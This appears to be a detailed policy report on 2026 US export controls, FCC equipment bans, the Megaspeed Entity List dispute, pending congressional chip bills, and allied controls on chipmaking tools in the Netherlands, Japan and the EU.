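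The last row follows from FCC guidance that excludes rectifiers, which only convert alternating current to direct current, as Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports. If the July wording did reach UPS units and server power supplies, it threatened equipment that nearly every data centre needs. The August wording mainly affects sites with their own batteries, solar panels or fuel cells. These sites can still get equipment, because the October approvals Steptoe lists include battery inverters from GE Grid Solutions and several inverter platforms from Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker.

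The Department of War explained that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid generally poses no risk to it. Any harm is local, and people at the site can usually manage it. This is a good reason if the aim is to protect the grid, but it is less convincing for a data centre, where losing backup power during an outage could stop a large amount of computing. According to Squire Patton Boggs, one of the incidents behind the original determination involved a foreign manufacturer that remotely shut down inverters it had already sold, after a commercial dispute with a distributor. A manufacturer could do the same to a networked UPS. The revision therefore removed a burden on data centres but may have left a gap in their security.

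It also resolved a conflict with tax law. Section 45X of the tax code gives a credit for making certain energy equipment in the United States, if no "prohibited foreign entity" gives material assistance. An inverter assembled in Ohio largely from Spanish parts might have earned that credit even though the FCC banned it as foreign because its parts failed the 65% test. Inverters eligible for the credit no longer count as foreign-produced. The Department of War argued that Congress and the president had already decided to treat them as domestic.

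The robot entry has no equivalent exception. A robot assembled in Ohio from the same proportion of Spanish parts still needs a conditional approval.

### One robot under every rule

Imagine a US company that makes a wheeled warehouse robot with a mechanical arm. It trains the robot's software on 1,000 H200s that it rents in Malaysia. It buys magnets in China and sends them to a Japanese company that builds them into motors. It then assembles the robot in Ohio, mostly from Japanese parts. These are the main rules it meets:

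| Step | Rule and authority | Does it apply? | Available relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in Malaysia | Licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia (BIS) | Yes, to the data centre's supply of chips | Exemption if the data centre has a US parent; otherwise a licence |
| | Remote-access rule (BIS) | No, if the company has no Chinese owners or clients | None needed |
| Buying magnets in China | Licence for magnets with dysprosium or terbium (MOFCOM) | Yes, if they contain either | A general or individual licence, or different magnets |
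| | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (MOFCOM) | Only if the robots are for the military | Magnets from outside China |
| Shipping motors from Japan | 0.1% rule (MOFCOM) | Not before 11 January 2027 | The current pause |
| Importing Japanese parts | Tariffs (the president and the US Trade Representative) | Probably, at a rate that depends on the part | Special rates for some Japanese goods |
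| | Ban on certain chips inside devices (FCC) | Only if a part contains a chip from a named supplier, such as Huawei's HiSilicon | A different chip |
| Selling the finished robot | Covered List (FCC, on the direction of national security agencies) | Yes | Conditional approval from the Department of War |

The Malaysian step is the easiest for the robot maker. Its 1,000 chips exceed the remote-access threshold, but that threshold counts only computing power for companies from restricted countries. The data centre operator will still ask who owns the robot maker, and this assessment could change if the robot maker provided its navigation model to a warehouse operator in Shanghai.

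A Malaysian-owned data centre would need a licence to import the chips. It might argue that the exemption should apply because the chips are for its American tenant. BIS has used similar reasoning against Chinese tenants, treating chips as "for" their main remote user. But the exemption covers chips "destined to" companies with a US headquarters or parent, and the data centre would be unwise to rely on its tenant's nationality without asking BIS.

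If the magnets contain dysprosium or terbium, the Chinese supplier needs an export licence, and a decision can take about nine weeks. If the 0.1% rule returns in January, the motors may also need Chinese permission to leave Japan.

The robot entry does not cover the Japanese parts, but the company must still find out whose chips are inside them. Legal 500 notes that there is no central list of the suppliers whose components can block a product, so the company would have to ask each Japanese manufacturer.

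The last step decides whether the company can sell the robot. If Japanese parts account for $7,000 of the $10,000 it spends on components, the domestic share is 30%, so the robot counts as foreign-produced. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), parts of unknown origin generally count as foreign, so poor records can lower the domestic share further.

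The company probably cannot avoid the component test by calling its robot an off-the-shelf product. In August the FCC set out the test for inverters with no exception for such products, and Mondaq (2026) advises inverter makers who had planned to rely on one to reconsider. The robot entry uses the same Buy American regulation. The FCC has not rewritten that entry, so the question is still open for robots, but the agency's view seems fairly clear.

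The company therefore needs a conditional approval, and its earlier choices reappear in the application. According to Morgan Lewis, an applicant must:

- list the origin of every component and any supplier it cannot replace
- name each owner with at least 5% of the equity
- give the nationality of its directors and senior executives
- state where the onboard software comes from, which is not a simple question for a model that Americans trained on chips in Malaysia
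- explain why it does not make the product in the United States

The Department of War may see the Chinese magnets as a weakness, while the magnet supplier must tell the Chinese government who will use them and why. Rival governments thus collect information about the same supply chain through their licensing systems, and a company that sells to civilian and military customers may find it awkward to satisfy both systems.

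Selling to government customers avoids only some of the controls. The FCC says that the ban does not affect sales to federal agencies, so the company could sell its robot to the Postal Service without an approval. The FCC's ban would not stop it from selling to the US Army either, but China bans exports of dual-use goods to US military users, so the Army's robots would need magnets from outside China.

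In this example, the company itself files only the application to the Department of War. The data centre or its supplier applies to BIS, and the magnet exporter applies to MOFCOM. Even if the company's own application is perfect, the company can miss its launch date because MOFCOM has not approved the exporter's.

### Waivers as a remedy

Intel got its waiver in six days. In June, the FCC (2026) took two weeks to grant Arcadyan, a router maker, a one-year waiver for hardware changes. The inverter revision came after 23 days, and the average conditional approval has taken about as long. These are short times for government decisions, partly because the head of one FCC office can sign a waiver without a vote of the commissioners.

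The delay is longer than the time from application to decision. The status of Intel's vehicles was uncertain from 28 July, so the company waited 86 days for certainty, most of them before it applied. Companies that postponed buying inverters in early August also lost time, even if the entry turned out not to cover their equipment.

The process has been fast, but its results are still hard to predict. Akin's advice on wired inverters was a sensible reading of the July text, but it was out of date in less than a month. Squire Patton Boggs points out that much of the guidance most helpful to industry is in a fact sheet and a page of questions and answers, while the notices have the legal force. The Department of War has no deadline for deciding on a conditional approval, and its guidance does not describe an appeal process.

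Waivers for hardware changes are becoming easier to predict. According to Cooley (2026), a change should not improve the device's performance or alter what it does, the company should not market the result as a new model, and a foreign part should not replace an American one. A company that wants to substitute an equivalent memory chip can therefore judge its chances fairly well. Approval still isn't automatic. In May, the FCC granted only part of AT&T's request for its routers (FCC's *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026)).

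The FCC has also tended to extend temporary relief. In January 2026 it allowed software updates for foreign drones until the start of 2027, and in May it extended that waiver to 2029 and broadened it. That is mildly encouraging for Intel, but the drone waiver covered security updates for a whole industry, which are easier to justify than one company's hardware changes.

Most of the companies known to have sought hardware waivers are large, including Intel, AT&T and Verizon. An application needs lawyers who know the FCC's rules and engineers who can describe each change. Companies can share the cost through a trade association. For example, NCTA (2026), in its *Petition for Expedited Waiver*, asked the FCC to let its members' suppliers substitute materials and memory modules in existing routers. A cable company too small to hire its own specialists could benefit from such a request.

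Smaller companies have received conditional approvals, including Matic Robots and Haystack Robotics, which are both much smaller than Intel. But successful applicants must report on their US production plans every quarter, and a company that sells a few dozen specialised machines a year may decide that the US market is not worth the reporting.

When a manufacturer leaves the US market, its existing customers are in the worst position. For example, a small hospital laundry with six of the manufacturer's foreign-made carts could not apply for a conditional approval, because it does not produce the carts. It could ask for a waiver to replace a discontinued part, but the legal fees might exceed the price of the cart, and it could not argue that national chip production was at stake, so it would probably run the carts until they broke.

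A waiver for a whole category avoids this problem because nobody has to apply. The software waiver of 28 July protected both the laundry and Intel, at least for updates that fit its terms, and the inverter revision helped every buyer of a UPS. Category-wide relief is riskier for the government because it also helps suppliers that officials might have refused individually. The inverter revision limited this risk by basing relief on whether a device can deliver power to the grid, which officials can check without investigating its owner.

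Waivers can ease conflicts and some cumulative burdens, but only within the authority of the agency that grants them. The FCC could let Intel replace a vehicle's wireless card, but it could not reduce a tariff on the card or give a Japanese supplier a Chinese licence for the magnets in a new motor. Waivers cannot close gaps, because they only loosen rules. If officials decide that networked UPS units are dangerous after all, they will need a new determination.

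## Which US agencies decide, and how they disagree

If US officials wanted to ban networked backup-power units, national security agencies would make the finding needed for a ban, and the FCC would have to act on it. Chip licences, company blacklists and tariffs each have a different process, and these processes differ most in what happens when departments disagree.

| Power | Who decides | Who else takes part | If departments disagree |
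|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS | The Departments of War, State and Energy recommend approval or refusal | Three levels of committee, then the president |
| Adding a company to the Entity List | A committee that Commerce chairs, by majority vote | State, War, Energy and sometimes the Treasury vote | Two further committees, then the president |
| Covered List | National security agencies | The FCC must carry out their determination | They have to agree before the FCC acts |
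| Conditional approval for a robot or inverter | Department of War, or Homeland Security for inverters | The FCC puts the exemption into effect | The guidance describes no appeal |
| Section 232 tariff | The president | Commerce investigates and recommends | The president settles it |

### How a disputed licence reaches the president

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell H200s to a company in Shenzhen. The State Department favours the sale and the Department of War opposes it. Under the regulation on licence review, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, these are the latest dates for each step, counting from the day BIS registers the application:

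1. Day 9: BIS refers the application to the other departments.
2. Day 39: the departments make their recommendations. One that wants a refusal must cite a legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
3. Day 53: the chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce civil servant, decides.
4. Day 58: the Department of War can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by day 69.
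5. Day 74: the secretary of war can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the commerce secretary chairs. It votes by day 85.
6. Day 90: a department that lost the vote can appeal to the president.

The time limit for reviewing a licence application pauses while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant or checks the buyer, so a licence can take much longer than the limit. Nvidia said its H200 applications took more than half a year.

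Few disputes go beyond the Operating Committee. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired it from 2015 to 2021, estimates in Bass Berry's *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications reached it and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions, or about 100 disputes and five to ten appeals for every 10,000 applications. These figures predate the H200 policy. Kim also found that disputes multiplied when new rules on Huawei left officials without clear standards, and case-by-case review of H200s gives them similar room to disagree.

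Companies learn the result of a licence application, but neither they nor the public learn which department objected. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. According to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Department of War has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. That department may review any licence application, but outsiders cannot tell whether it objected to these sales and was overruled or never objected.

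### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power and has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips. Commerce began investigating it in 2024 for suspected diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a prohibited one. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List for another 17 months.

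There are conflicting accounts of the handover. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

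The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an affair with her. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. China denies the spying allegation, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators had not reached a conclusion.

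The day after the resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, State, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". This is puzzling because a majority of the Entity List committee can add a company, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The committee consists of Commerce, State, War, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, so Bessent's side had three of the five votes if the Treasury took part.

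The timetable probably explains this. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires a vote within 30 days of the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulating a proposal. If the chair never circulated one, the 30 days never began, and the other departments had no vote to win or appeal.

Commerce may have had reasons to wait. Listing a company can alert it to a criminal inquiry, although Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the June 2025 inspection. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. Critics suspect private interests, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced the department. The Times also reported that a company due to run a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese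 technology group is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. This raises the question of a conflict of interest but doesn't show that one affected any decision. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

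On 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Supplying them with anything covered by US export rules now requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

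Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objects that Megaspeed's entry lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS replies that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Both can be right, because other rules already cover advanced chips made abroad. The footnote would matter mainly for less advanced goods, such as a foreign-made chip just below the thresholds.

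### Who wrote the remote-access rule

BIS issued the remote-access rule in the same weeks and described it in the press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The rule still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, because the Treasury cannot amend the export regulations itself. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule this way and thought it might point to a breakdown in coordination.

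Companies ask BIS about questions that the rule's wording leaves unsettled, and BIS staff must then interpret a text that other departments drafted.

Officials and critics give different motives for the rule. BIS says it brings rentals into line with the limits on shipping chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy over Jensen Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted by Global Times, blamed "departmental power struggles" and argued that the exemption for US companies also shows a commercial motive.

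The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content. BIS had already backed the House's bill on remote access. The rule is 132 pages long and appeared less than three weeks after the Times story, so officials had probably started drafting it before the story ran. Its text and preamble contradict each other on recommender systems, which suggests that they finished in a hurry.

### A fixed limit or a bargaining counter

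Trump said there were "two different views" in the Megaspeed dispute, one friendlier to China and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and that both were acceptable. The same disagreement appears in chip policy. In July 2025 the administration was easing technology controls while it looked for leverage in trade talks, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). It let Nvidia sell the H20 again as part of a truce in which China was to restore supplies of rare earths. Later that year it suspended the Affiliates Rule in a similar exchange.

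Twenty national security specialists wrote to Lutnick opposing the H20 decision. They argued that the chip would help the Chinese military run AI models and that Chinese orders would leave fewer chips for American companies. They also warned that China might ask for more concessions once it saw the United States trade away a security control, according to SoylentNews' *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs*. Bargaining also weakens the legal and diplomatic case for a control, since an ally asked to give up sales can reasonably wonder whether Washington will soon make the same concession to Beijing.

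Supporters of bargaining point out that China controls materials that American factories cannot yet replace, so the US may have to go without them if it refuses to trade anything. They also doubt that strict controls work. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, worried that blocking the H20 could cede ground to Chinese companies, and Jensen Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. Huang's argument is somewhat weaker now because the Chinese government is holding back H200s, which protects Huawei whatever Washington allows.

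Pausing the Affiliates Rule was a safer concession than releasing chips. China can cut its magnet shipments again the following month, and the United States could then reinstate a suspended rule in a day but could not recall chips it had sold.

The officials do not divide neatly into two camps. Bessent pressed for the Megaspeed listing, yet a week later said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed. He also said Trump did not want China to have any Nvidia chips above the H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The H200 matches the H100 in TPP but has faster memory, so the approved sales stay within that limit if it is measured by TPP but exceed it if it is measured by memory speed.

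### What Congress would take out of the president's hands

Congress is considering four bills on chips and chip-making tools. Three would reduce the executive's discretion, and the Remote Access Security Act would increase it.

| Bill | What the executive could no longer choose | What it could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Whether to license Blackwell-class chips for China | Probably sales of H200-class chips |
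| Chip Security Act | Whether to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad | The method, such as location checks or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Whether to restrict more foreign-made chip-making tools if talks with allies fail | Permission to service restricted machines in China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing | Whether to require licences for remote access, under a clear new power |

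As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would have required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked one by a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That is a weak check, because the president can veto a joint resolution and would usually want to defend a licence that his own officials had approved. The revised bill avoids this problem with an outright ban. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland's later article, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, gives its length as at least 18 months. The revised bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, so part of the Remote Access Security Act's purpose may survive even if that bill expires in January.

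The MATCH Act's sponsors have made some concessions. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one lets them ask for US permission. Nvidia's industry group had called chip tracking untested, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require independent cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for locating chips.

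Negotiators are attaching the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Both houses must still pass the final bill and the president must sign it. Late changes are possible. At the same stage a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House secured the removal of the Gain AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers first.

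In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though, and Congress overrode him. Republican leaders also have a reason to act now, because Democrats take over both chambers in January and could write stricter terms.

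Supporters see the bills as a way to stop presidents from bargaining with export controls. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that they would put the controls into law that no president could trade away. But Congress is slow to correct mistakes. BIS rewrote its memory-chip limits within weeks of finding that they missed their target, while a threshold fixed in a statute could stay wrong for years.

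### Whether BIS can do the work

These rules add to the work of BIS, a small agency. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency money that Congress had given it. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* puts this at 10.5% of the agency's budget, which implies a total of about $190 million. That is less than the $252 million penalty that Applied Materials paid this year. In August 2025 an official told Reuters that the backlog of licence applications was the longest in more than three decades.

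The remote-access rule will soon test this capacity. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, but BIS may take 90 days to decide. A data centre that applied on 1 December could still be waiting on 1 March even if BIS met its own deadline. Case-by-case review also takes more staff time than a presumption of denial, because officials must examine each customer.

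Commerce and Justice say they have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, and that export-control penalties have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). The charges are a sign of real effort. The penalty figure is weaker evidence of capacity, since a few large settlements can account for most of the total.

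### One office, or the same definitions

Proposals to merge the agencies are older than the chip controls. In 2010 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, called for a single licensing agency and a single control list. Congress never created the agency, although Commerce and State later aligned some of their definitions by regulation. In 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed one "economic statecraft" entity that would include BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and the Pentagon's technology-security staff.

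A merged office could prevent one department from issuing a rule while publicly attributing it to another, but it would not necessarily have listed Megaspeed sooner. The departments already had a committee to settle that question, and the trouble seems to have been that one of them controlled the agenda. The head of a single office would control the agenda completely. Kim similarly objects to a 2021 proposal in Congress that would have let any one agency's view dominate licensing decisions, arguing that the balance between departments keeps politics out of individual cases. Kim ran the process and has a stake in defending it, but the objection applies equally to a merger. Neither the 2010 nor the 2025 plan would have included the FCC's Covered List or the president's tariffs, so a robot maker would still have faced separate regimes.

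Common definitions would cut costs, and agencies can adopt some without Congress. They would help companies most where two rules require nearly the same information, such as the US production plans that drone makers submit to both the FCC process and Commerce. They would help less where the rules have different aims. A single test of "foreign" could not suit both the robot ban, which depends on how many parts are domestic, and the chip rules, which depend on who owns the buyer.

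A narrower change would address the Megaspeed problem by starting the committee's 30 days when any member submits a proposal. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, took a similar approach with a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. A deadline would have exposed the disagreement much earlier, but the final appeal still goes to the president, who can decide that relations with China matter more.

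## Coordination between governments

Even a single US agency with one set of definitions could not keep chip-making tools out of China if Dutch and Japanese companies went on selling them. *Backfilling*, in which suppliers in one country sell what another country's export controls have blocked, explains much of the friction between Washington and its allies.

### What a country loses by acting alone

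Suppose a buyer spends $100 million a year on tools, $60 million of it in country A and $40 million in country B. The tools are similar, so if one country stops selling, companies in the other can replace three-quarters of what the buyer loses. Suppose also that each government would give up $0.70 of its own companies' sales to keep $1 worth of tools from the buyer. The last two columns combine that benefit with the change in sales (all figures in millions of dollars):

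| Who controls | A's sales | B's sales | Buyer receives | Net result for A | Net result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 85 | 85 | −49.5 | +55.5 |
| B only | 90 | 0 | 90 | +37 | −33 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +30 |

If A acts alone, it gives up $60 million of sales and the buyer ends up only $15 million short. Both governments prefer joint controls to none, but each does better by selling, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither will impose controls without some way to hold the other to an agreement.

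A country that imposes controls first, hoping others will follow, makes it more expensive for them to do so. If the two countries act together from the start, B gives up $40 million of sales. If A goes first, B's companies take over A's customers, and joining later costs B $85 million.

The result depends heavily on the share of lost sales that the other country can replace. If that share is *s*, a government acting alone breaks even only if it values each dollar of denied tools at 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) dollars of sales. This threshold is $1 if the other country can replace none of the lost sales, $4 in the example, and $10 if it can replace 90%. A government that values denial above the threshold will therefore act alone, but the threshold rises quickly as *s* increases.

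The example also assumes that the buyer cannot make tools at home. If Chinese toolmakers could supply $30 million of them once A and B had both stopped, joint controls would leave A $11 million worse off than no controls, though B would still be $9 million better off. Finally, the example includes no payments or penalties. Staying out is worth $25.5 million more to B than joining A, so a payment or penalty larger than that would change B's decision.

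### Chip-making tools

Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five largest makers of chipmaking tools in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. Of the five, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese.

That growth does not by itself show backfilling. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives China's share of 2024 revenue as up to 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials. Applied Materials, an American company, thus depended on China as much as ASML did, which suggests that many of the sales were of tools that all three governments allowed. Better evidence of backfilling is that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased sales to restricted Chinese companies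 as Washington tightened its rules on American companies, according to Taipei Times (2025). ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* adds that these sales were legal because the three countries' rules did not match.

The two-country example fits etching and deposition tools best, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials. It fits lithography badly because no American company makes the advanced machines that ASML sells, so ASML isn't picking up sales that American companies have lost. Dutch controls on those machines would work well even if few other countries adopted them, which helps explain why the United States has pressed the Netherlands so hard.

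The Netherlands began licensing exports of advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines on 1 September 2023. It extended the requirement to older immersion machines a year later (Dutch government, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Certain measuring and inspection equipment has also needed a licence since 1 April 2025 (Dutch government, *Klever*, 2025). The rules apply to every destination outside the EU, and officials judge each application separately.

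One effect of the 2024 extension of Dutch controls was to change which government issued some licences. The United States already required licences to ship two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from the Netherlands to China. ASML (2024) said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead, under a provision of the US regulations that lifts the US requirement where equivalent foreign controls apply. The Dutch government regained control over these decisions by adopting a rule close to the American one.

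Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking tool to its export control list in July 2023, 11 of them for deposition. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023) notes that these controls also cover programs designed for using the listed tools. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes three further rounds. In May 2025 Japan added items for more advanced transistors and quantum computing. Since October 2025 exporters of ordinary chips and inspection equipment have had to check who will use them and for what, even if the goods are not on the control list. In February 2026 Japan extended its controls to equipment containing certain reprogrammable chips. Previously, the controls stopped applying to these chips once a manufacturer built them into a larger product.

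| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China and other named countries | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler procedures for 42 countries and regions |
| Licence decisions | Usually refusal for advanced Chinese plants | Case by case | Individual review for China; refusal if military diversion is a concern |
| Older immersion machines | Depends on overlay and the buyer | Licence for the NXT:1970i and later models | Immersion equipment is on the list |
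| Servicing tools in advanced Chinese plants | US companies may not | Companies may | Companies may |

Neither ally names China in these rules. Hamamoto thinks Japan left it out deliberately, so that its controls would be based on the risk of diversion rather than on a particular country. The gap is smaller in practice than in law, because Japanese licences for advanced tools bound for China are hard to get.

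Governments' controls on servicing differ widely. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that toolmakers station staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. The Netherlands and Japan both allow this in plants known to make advanced chips, even for machines that their companies could no longer sell there. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), more than 300 ASML machines are running in China, and two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. A new sales ban would have little effect on those two companies before about 2029, while a servicing ban would affect them much sooner.

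### How the MATCH Act would force the issue

The MATCH Act, which negotiators are attaching to the annual US defence bill, would change the allies' choice by threatening to control their companies' exports from Washington. The U.S. Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), as its House sponsors introduced it in April, sets out a timetable that runs from the day it becomes law:

1. US agencies start talks immediately with every allied country that makes the relevant tools.
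2. By day 60 they list the tools and the Chinese plants that the controls should cover.
3. By day 150 they either certify that all those allies have matching controls or list the ones that don't.
4. For each ally on that list, they extend US rules to its exports of the tools, and require a licence, which they would normally refuse, for servicing equipment in the covered plants.

The agencies can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps. If the law were signed on 20 December 2026, the Netherlands and Japan would have until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. Changes to the text since April include a looser rule on servicing.

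The April text would cover all immersion lithography machines regardless of overlay, removing the distinction US rules now draw between newer and older models. It would also let the United States claim authority over a foreign tool with any controlled American content. Existing plants in China owned by companies from friendly countries, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt. An ally that adopted matching controls could get the US ones lifted, but the agencies would have to restore them if the ally later backed out. ChinaTalk expects the act to make the controls almost impossible to change, but the April text expires after five years.

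The Dutch government objects mainly to the act's method. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in June that each country is responsible for its own laws and that the Netherlands opposes extraterritorial legislation. Sjoerdsma also defended Dutch licensing as neutral between countries because it judges each application on its merits, whereas the act calls for a policy of refusal towards China. An earlier parliamentary exchange (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026) records that the prime minister and two other ministers raised the issue in the United States during a royal visit.

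ASML also has revenue at stake. It earned 33% of its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion in China, though it expected the share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14–15%. That is several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue that IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives as the usual estimate. Dassen most likely included lost machine sales, since few customers would buy a machine that nobody is allowed to repair.

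Some experts think a servicing ban would stop the machines within a year, while IO+ reports that output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk doubts that the plants would stop, because ASML and Tokyo Electron employ mostly Chinese engineers there, who could continue the work for new employers. Parts are a harder problem. A lithography machine regularly needs a new laser light source, and it is unclear whether the act would stop independent Japanese suppliers from delivering one. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might eventually supply them instead. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already near the level that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography is well behind, so a ban would probably do the most damage in lithography, where ASML is strongest.

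The closest precedent is the Reagan administration's 1982 order that American companies and their European subsidiaries stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and the United States withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is imperfect because the allies have had years of warning this time and have far less at stake than their energy supply. The allies would also find it harder to defy Washington now, because ASML cannot build its machines without American parts, including light sources from its own subsidiary in San Diego. In the two-country example, Washington's threat corresponds to a penalty well above $25.5 million.

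### The European Union's divided powers

The Netherlands faces this pressure largely alone because each EU member state decides on its own exporters' licence applications. EU law sets a common list of dual-use goods, but a state can add controls of its own for reasons of public security, as the Dutch did for lithography. Other member states may apply those additions to their own exporters but do not have to. A German company making a similar component therefore does not need a licence simply because the Netherlands has begun to require one, so backfilling is possible even inside the single market.

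European chip policy combines EU-wide and national measures. The European Chips Act of 2023 sets a common target of 20% of world production by 2030 and creates a system for monitoring shortages. National governments provide most of the subsidies, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, must approve.

The EU's 2020 "toolbox" for 5G mobile networks recommended that governments restrict high-risk suppliers, and in 2023 the European Commission singled out Huawei and ZTE. Member states applied the recommendations very unevenly. In January 2026 the Commission proposed turning them into law through a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, the EU could designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, identify high-risk suppliers from them, and ban those suppliers' components from critical equipment in 18 sectors. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove such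 components. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

Electricity supply and storage are among the 18 sectors, so the proposal could cover solar and battery inverters, most of which come from Chinese companies. Some governments have already acted. Lithuania, for example, passed a law in 2024 that bars companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. Operators there can keep a Chinese inverter if the manufacturer cannot control it remotely, which addresses the security risk directly and costs much less than replacing the equipment.

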